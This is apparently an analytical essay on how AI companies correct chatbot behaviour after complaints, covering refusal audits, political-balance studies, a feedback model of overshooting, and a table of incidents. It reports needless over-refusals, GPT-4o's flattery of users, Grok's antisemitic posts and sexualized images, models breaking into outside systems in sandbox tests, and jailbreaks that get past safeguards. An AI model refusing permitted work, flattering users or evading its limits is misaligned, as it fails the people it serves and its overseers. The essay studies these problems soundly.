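Weidener and colleagues call the change in Opus 4.7 "a calibration regression, not a safety improvement". They show that it made the model less useful to biologists. It is harder to establish that safety didn't improve, because Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use request and no later version could do better on this test. If Anthropic had made its safeguards harder to evade with disguised requests, the table would show only the added needless refusals. J also weights both kinds of error equally, while Anthropic considers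 answering a biological weapons request far worse than refusing a harmless one. And the dual-use requests describe plausible research, so refusing all of them may be excessive.

The cause of the change is unclear. As a possible cause, the researchers point to training on human ratings, which tends to make models overcautious in ambiguous areas. But they also found that the Claude models gave essentially the same reason, safety policy, for 99.8% of their refusals. They think this looks more like a filter with a few standard messages than a model judging each case. If a filter was responsible, the change was probably not a side effect of training. Anthropic may have decided to be stricter about biology. Two months later, when it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology block, it said it thought the danger had grown.

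The test also measured all three versions as Anthropic was running them in May 2026, so it can't show how Opus 4.5 behaved when it was new.

### The model or the filter

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 requests from ten public test sets to six models and used the technical data returned with each answer to separate the filter's decisions from the model's. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that sound dangerous, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier was therefore responsible for 73.7% of Opus 5's over-refusals on this test.

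The proportion depends on the test and the model. On another set of harmless requests, Opus 5 itself refused slightly more than the classifier blocked, and across all 7,664 requests the two counts were almost equal. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 had no such blocks, but the model itself refused 32.8% of OR-Bench-Hard. Someone who saw only the totals, 23.6% for Opus 5 and 32.8% for Haiku 4.5, wouldn't know that Anthropic could reduce most of the first figure by retraining a classifier but would have to change the model to reduce the second.

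A company can replace a filter while the model and its version number stay the same, so a sudden jump in the refusal rate on one subject does not necessarily mean that the model has changed. A new filter might explain how a model's behavior on one topic could change within two weeks, as in the Israel result, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that is what happened.

Jordan also found that some older tests have become too easy. On XSTest, where Llama 2 had refused to help people kill time, none of the six models refused more than 2.8% of the safe questions. A company could now loosen or tighten its rules considerably without much effect on its XSTest score.

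### Political requests across companies

Refusals are only one way for a model to treat political subjects unequally. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models pairs of matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and gun rights. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it wrote a ten-point critique. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and instead offered criticisms of particular laws and movements.

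The team used another language model to score each model on two scales. One measures whether the tone and framing are the same for both sides, and the other measures how much the model helps. Using both prevents a model from looking fair just by being equally unhelpful to everybody.

| Model | Same tone for both sides | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
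| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The team also ran a public test from Anthropic that checks whether a model helps both sides equally. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. The two Grok models in the table differ more from each other than most of the rival companies' models do, so knowing which company made a model doesn't help much in predicting how its next one will behave. The scores don't show whether Grok's public scandals in 2025 influenced these results.

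Phan and colleagues found that the even-handedness instruction in Claude's system prompt, which Anthropic has published, made Claude's tone more balanced but reduced its helpfulness by about as much. A company that used such an instruction to answer complaints about political bias could expect complaints about evasiveness next. Further training worked better. Using about 1,000 training prompts, the team raised a small open model's scores from 20.9% to 61.5% on tone and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness. The team designed both the training and the scales, which probably inflates these gains, but the model's score on Anthropic's test also rose, from 82% to 98%.

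*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) adds the complication that a model may treat users differently according to their politics. The study tested assistants from six companies in conversations that randomly varied the user's political identity. Between two versions of one product, the assistant's handling of political topics changed but its average position did not. If an assistant became more willing to argue with conservatives about immigration and with liberals about guns, for example, its overall bias score might not change.

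### Changes with and without a controversy

The audits found only one clear response to public complaints, the lower refusal rate that OpenAI announced for GPT-5. People had objected to ChatGPT's needless refusals since early 2023, so this was a slow response to a long-running complaint rather than a reaction to a scandal. But much of the measured difference comes from fewer refusals over length. The drop in needless refusals with Claude 3 is a better example of such a response.

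GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel and both OpenAI models' refusals about abortion coincided with major news about a war and a state law, not about ChatGPT. If OpenAI changed its rules deliberately, it may have been trying to prevent a controversy. Neither an incident database nor a list of famous reversals would include such a change.

The tightening in Opus 4.7 was the largest change that any of the audits measured, and it has no obvious public cause. Developers complained that its safety classifier blocked too much, but only after Anthropic had released the model. Companies can evidently make big changes to a model's behavior without a public controversy prompting them.

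Refusal audits can miss the kinds of problems that incident databases record. Counting refusals would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's praise of Hitler, because both problems were in the answers the models gave. Even together, the two sources don't give a complete list of changes to behavior rules, and nobody can yet say what share of those changes followed a controversy.

To estimate that share, researchers would need to test models just before and just after many controversies, on the disputed subject and on unrelated ones for comparison. They can't know in advance which subject will become controversial, so they would have to test many subjects all the time. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman every week would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year for three models. Repeating each request often enough to rule out chance could multiply that by a hundred, to more than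 $1 million.

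## Testing whether corrections settle or swing

No outsider has measured one chatbot's strictness on one subject often enough to show whether its maker's corrections settle or swing. Simple arithmetic can still show which conditions would produce each result, and the known cases allow a rough comparison.

### A simple feedback model

Suppose one number describes how strict a chatbot is about some subject, and another describes how strict it should be. Let e be the first minus the second. The chatbot refuses too much when e is positive and allows too much when e is negative.

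The company corrects the chatbot in rounds. Complaints take time to arrive and fixes take time to build, so assume that each correction answers the gap of one round earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−1)

Here t is the round number and k is how strongly the company responds. If k is 0.5, the company makes half the change that the earlier gap called for. If k is 1, it makes the whole change, even if it has fixed part of the problem in the meantime.

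In this example, the chatbot is too strict by 10 in each of the first two rounds.

| Round | Gap if k = 0.25 | Gap if k = 0.5 | Gap if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 5 | 1.9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.1 | −1.25 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 |

When k is 0.5, the chatbot is exactly right in round 3, but the company is still answering complaints from round 2, when the chatbot was too strict by 5. It therefore loosens the rules by another 2.5, which makes the chatbot too lenient. The swings then fade, each a quarter the size of the one before. When k is 1, the company fixes the whole problem by round 2 and then makes the same correction again, which leaves the chatbot as lenient as it used to be strict. This cycle repeats every six rounds.

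We can find where the pattern changes by assuming that the gap is multiplied by a fixed number r every round. The equation then becomes r² − r + k = 0, so r = (1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2. For k up to 1/4, r is a real number between 0 and 1, and a gap that starts out steady shrinks toward zero without overshooting. Above 1/4, the quantity under the square root is negative, so the gap swings back and forth. The height of the swings is multiplied by √k each round, so they fade if k is below 1, continue at the same height if k is 1, and grow if k is above 1.

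The delay causes most of the overshooting and swinging. If a company could respond to the current gap, a k of 1 would close it in one round, and a smaller k would never overshoot. If each correction instead responded to the gap from two rounds earlier, overshooting would begin at a k of about 0.15, and the swings would stop fading at about 0.62. A company that learns about problems late therefore has to correct them more gently.

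This model is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Companies don't publish anything like e or k, and a real round can last a day for a prompt edit or months for a new AI model.

### What the simple model leaves out

Small errors rarely make headlines, so suppose the company ignores any gap smaller than 3, and k is 0.5. The gap then goes 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5 and stays there. From outside, the corrections seem to have settled, but they have stopped slightly past the target. Reporters notice a dangerous answer sooner than a needless refusal, so a real chatbot is more likely to end up slightly too strict.

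Companies fix some small errors without a scandal. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Claude Fable 5 passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model the day after its launch, but soon began answering it normally.

The desired level of strictness can also change. A chatbot that can't help anyone make a weapon needs fewer rules about biology than one that can. If a more capable version changes e from 0 to −10, the company has to tighten its rules, even though the old rules were right for the old version. A change of government can shift the desired level too. Someone who sees only that a company tightened a rule and later loosened it can't tell whether the company overshot or the desired level changed.

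Finally, two groups of users may want different levels of strictness, say 40 and 60. A company that chooses 50 misses both targets by 10. If it moves to 60 to satisfy the second group, it misses the first group's target by 20. No value of k can satisfy both groups, and a company that responds to whichever group complained last will keep moving back and forth. Separate rules for each group would solve this if the company can tell which group each user belongs to.

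### A stricter threshold or a better classifier

In the feedback model, a company can only become stricter or more lenient, but a real company can also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. These invented figures compare three versions of its safety classifier.

| | Original | Stricter threshold | Retrained |
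|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 149,850 | 9,990 |

With the stricter threshold, the company catches 90 more harmful requests and blocks 99,900 more harmless ones, or 1,110 for each extra catch. It is no better at telling the two apart. Youden's J, the share of harmful requests caught minus the share of harmless ones blocked, falls slightly from 0.85 to 0.84. Retraining raises J to 0.96 and reduces both kinds of error below their original levels.

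The stricter threshold still catches 20 more harmful requests than the retrained classifier does. For each of those 20, it blocks about 7,000 extra requests, which a company might accept for biological weapons but not for political jokes.

To tell whether a company has reversed a correction, an auditor would have to test harmful requests as well as harmless ones. If a company tightened its threshold during a scandal and later retrained the classifier, the number of harmless requests it blocked would triple and then fall by more than 90%, which would look like a reversal. But the classifier would end up missing 30 harmful requests, down from 100 originally, so the company would not have returned to its old mistake.

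A real update can combine both kinds of change. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block in August 2026, it said the classifier had become better at recognizing subtle differences. Its diagram also showed the boundary moving toward the dangerous requests, through questions that were very probably harmless.

Anthropic has another reason for blocking such questions that the arithmetic doesn't include. Many jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past safeguards, unlock only one narrow behavior. If the company also blocks a wide range of harmless requests similar to the dangerous ones, a minor jailbreak will usually unlock only harmless requests. Anthropic classified the technique that Amazon's researchers found as a minor jailbreak of this kind. Some false positives therefore protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet, though it is hard to say how many are worth having.

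### The cases compared

The table below lists cases in which a company changed an AI product's behavior after outsiders objected to that product or a similar one. A case settled if the company kept its correction, even if it later refined or relaxed it. It swung if the company dropped or reversed a correction. It split users if different groups ended up with different rules. It ended in withdrawal if the company removed the disputed product or feature and had not restored it by December 5, 2026. If two outcomes fit, the table gives the later one.

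Day counts start at the release of the disputed behavior, except in the three cases about minors, where they start at the news report or lawsuit. Meta removed its rule allowing chatbots to flirt with children before the report came out, so its row starts with the change that followed.

| Case | First change | Days taken | Tool | Later change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Bot taken offline | Under 1 | Shutdown | Zo, a stricter successor | Withdrawal |
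| AI Dungeon, 2021 | Filter on sexual content involving children | Unknown | Blocklist | Gentler enforcement, fallback | Settled |
| Galactica demo, 2022 | Demo taken offline | 2 | Shutdown | None known | Withdrawal |
| Bing, 2023 | Five-turn limit | Under 14 | Usage cap | Limit raised to 30 | Settled |
| Llama 2 refusals, 2023 | Safety prompt removed | Unknown | Prompt edit | Llama 3 trained to refuse less | Settled |
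| Claude 2.1 refusals, 2024 | Claude 3 refuses less | Unknown | Training | None known for ordinary requests | Settled |
| Gemini images, 2024 | More varied people in pictures | Unknown | Tuning | Images of people paused | Swung |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Less satire, fewer summaries | Unknown | Filters | None known | Settled |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Less flattery | 3 | Prompt edit, rollback | Warmer GPT-5, then more restraint | Swung |
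| Grok's politics, July 2025 | Prompt line removed | Under 1 | Prompt edit, pause | Line restored | Swung |
| GPT-4o's removal, 2025 | Return promised to subscribers | 1 | Old model restored | Final retirement | Withdrawal |
| Meta chatbots and minors, 2025 | Training not to flirt with minors | Weeks | Training | Further controls promised | Split |
| ChatGPT and teenagers, 2025 | Parental controls | Weeks | Account settings | Age prediction, teenage version | Split |
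| Character.AI, 2025 | Open-ended chats closed to minors | About a year | Usage cap, age checks | Bankruptcy | Split |
| Sora 2 characters, 2025 | Opt-in rule promised | 3 | Permission rule | App closed | Withdrawal |
| Grok image editing, 2026 | Paying users only, new filters | About 15 | Access limit, filters | Wider limits | Still open |
| Muse Image tagging, 2026 | Feature removed | 3 | Shutdown | None known | Withdrawal |
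| Fable 5's hidden limit, 2026 | Limit made visible | 1 | Classifier, fallback | None known | Settled |
| Fable 5's biology block, 2026 | Narrower block | 59 | Retrained classifier | Further narrowing, verified access | Split |

Six of the 19 cases settled, five ended in withdrawal, four split users and three swung. The remaining case, Grok's image editing, fits none of these groups because xAI kept tightening its limits and people kept getting past them. This matches a very small k in the feedback model, where the company moves in the right direction but so slowly that the original complaint continues.

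In eight cases the company made its first change within three days, and only one of those settled, compared with five of the other 11. This doesn't show that speed is harmful, because the tools that work within three days are mostly switches, prompt edits and rollbacks, which are also the bluntest. A company also can't split its users into groups that quickly, because it first has to find out who they are. In two of the cases, OpenAI closed Sora and retired GPT-4o months after its quick first changes, at least partly for other reasons.

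The coding also depends partly on judgment. Bing counts as settled because Microsoft kept a limit and never had to lower it again, although it gave up most of the original restriction. Gemini counts as a swing on the assumption that Google varied the people in its pictures in response to older complaints about bias. Treating the two GPT-4o disputes as one case would add another swing.

Combining Anthropic's cases into one series would also make its corrections appear to swing. Claude 2.1 refused too much, Claude 3 refused less, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were stricter again about biology, and Fable 5.2 was looser than the version before it. But the early complaints concerned requests like outlining a novel, and the models became far more capable between the early and later cases. Treating them all as one question would mistake a change in how strict the rules needed to be for overcorrection.

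Selection bias is a bigger problem. Most of these cases are in the table because reporters covered them, and a dramatic reversal attracts more coverage than a rule that stays in place, so the table probably overrepresents swings. It omits BlenderBot 3, which Meta left online despite bad press, and the complaints that companies ignored and nobody remembers. The table therefore can't show how often complaints lead to corrections or what share of corrections last.

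The newer cases have also had less time to change. Muse Image's tagging feature had been gone for less than five months by December 2026, and Meta could still bring it back. Several of the cases that look settled may have changed since anyone last checked them.

### Attention fades

A correction can also stop changing because people have stopped paying attention. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) argues that Americans rarely stay focused on a domestic problem for long. At first only experts worry about it. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which expects a quick solution. People gradually realize that a real solution would be expensive and take away something many of them enjoy. They become discouraged or bored and turn to another problem, leaving the first largely unsolved.

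By this account, a quiet period after a correction may show only that people have stopped paying attention. Grok's July 2025 scandal fits well, since xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims while people were watching and restored it about a week later. The image scandal fits too, since investigators still found sexualized fakes of famous women on Grok's platform in June 2026, five months after xAI promised to stop them.

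Downs also listed three features of problems that go through this cycle, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). A minority suffers from the problem much more than most people do, the problem comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting or has stopped being exciting. Sexualized fakes have the first two features, because they seriously hurt relatively few people and are made with a tool that many others enjoy.

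Needless refusals are different because they annoy many users directly. Those users keep noticing the problem without news coverage, which may be why complaints about refusals have continued since 2023. It would also explain why Microsoft kept raising Bing's turn limit after the headlines had stopped, once without publicizing the change.

Downs observed that the institutions and programs people create while they are alarmed almost always survive and often have some effect. OpenAI's release tests for sycophancy could survive in the same way. But Downs was describing national problems like poverty and pollution, which usually got attention only after the worst had passed. Grok's image scandal broke out within days of the new editing button's release, while the abuse was still growing.

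### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have a different explanation for why complaints reverse. *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) starts from the idea that people decide whether to ask for more or less of a policy by comparing what they have with what they want. If P* is the level of spending the public prefers and P is the actual level, the demand for more is R = P* − P. Demand can therefore fall either because people changed their minds or because the government gave them what they asked for. If the government spends more than they wanted, the same people will ask for less.

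To test this, Wlezien used annual surveys from 1977 to 1991 that asked Americans whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount in various areas. He calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". He then compared changes in net support with changes in the money Congress approved, after allowing for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. Each 1% increase in defense funding was associated with a drop of about 2.7 points in net support for more defense spending.

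People reacted much less to social spending. A 1% increase in total funding for five social areas came with a drop of only 0.18 points, and people mostly didn't react to changes in individual programs. Wlezien suggests they had less information about those programs. In a later interview, *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Niskanen Center, 2022), Wlezien and his colleague Stuart Soroka said that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading.

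The thermostat is a simple explanation of ChatGPT's changes in tone. Users complained about flattery, OpenAI reduced it, and the demand for warmth rose. The thermostat also predicts that people will push back most against changes they can see. OpenAI did not announce that GPT-4.1 had begun refusing more material about Israel, and researchers found the change only by testing for it. People protested against Fable 5's hidden limit only after reading about it in the system card.

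Wlezien's surveys covered the general public, but AI companies hear mostly from people who choose to complain. If the people who mocked ChatGPT's flattery were not the people who later wanted GPT-4o back, the complaints changed because different people were complaining, and the thermostat model does not explain the change.

OpenAI could test this by asking the same random sample of users every month whether ChatGPT is too warm, too cold or about right. If users changed their answers after an update, that would support the thermostat explanation. If users disagreed with one another and each kept giving the same answer, OpenAI would have more reason to offer a choice of tones than to keep adjusting the default.

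Wlezien also found that demand for a policy can change for reasons unrelated to that policy. When Americans felt more threatened by the Soviet Union, they wanted more defense spending and less social spending, even though the social programs hadn't changed. A frightening cyberattack could similarly make people want stricter rules for AI in general, including on subjects where the existing rules work well.

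### Learning from one scandal

Companies may also correct the wrong thing because they have so little experience to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations interpret rare events. An organization needs its members to agree on what happened and to interpret it correctly. These needs can conflict, because a simple story is easier to agree on than a complicated one.

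After a scandal, a company has to give the public an explanation within days. Someone at OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's flattery to the system prompt, but the company soon attributed it to training. xAI blamed old code for Grok's antisemitic posts and didn't mention the similar instruction it had added on purpose. A company that settles on the wrong explanation can make a large correction without removing the cause. It can also fix only the example that people complained about, as OpenAI did when it stopped Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr.

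March and colleagues say an organization can learn more from a rare event by studying it in more detail or by simulating experience it hasn't had. Anthropic did the first when it searched hundreds of millions of test records for cases of its models breaking into outside systems. Its tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes are an example of the second, since they show how a model behaves when it has a chance to escape but can't harm anybody.

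This theory predicts that companies will correct problems better when those problems produce many examples. Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 fit the prediction, because users could report many needless refusals and both companies trained their next models on examples of the problem. Gemini's pictures and Grok's posts were single dramatic incidents, and the corrections to both swung. But these incidents were also much more political, so the number of examples may not explain the difference.

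### The case for acting quickly

The risk of overshooting is not a good reason to wait. In the feedback model, swings come from strong reactions to old information, so a company that reacts sooner can react more strongly without overshooting.

Waiting also lets the harm continue. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok was making about 270,000 sexualized images a day around New Year 2026, roughly 2,000 of them of children. At that rate, another week spent designing a better filter would have allowed almost two million more. Nobody can recall images that other people have already saved, so the harm from waiting is harder to undo than a decision to switch the feature off.

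The classifier example gives a way to weigh a temporary restriction. Suppose the million requests arrive every week and retraining takes four weeks. Using the stricter threshold during those four weeks stops 360 more harmful requests but also blocks 399,600 more harmless ones. That may well be worth it if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but if they concern insulting jokes, the company should probably leave the threshold alone until the better classifier is ready.

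Quick restrictions have their own risk, which follows from Downs's argument. Once people stop paying attention, nobody outside the company presses it to remove a measure it meant to be temporary. Microsoft avoided this with Bing by starting to relax its limit after four days. A company could also commit in advance to a review date.

It would help to measure how serious a problem is before the press or a government reacts to it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic would begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity, but could take the time to build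 a precise fix for minor ones.

Such a scale would tie the strength of a correction to the harm instead of the publicity, but only if everyone with power over the company accepted the score. The government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a technique that Anthropic considered minor.
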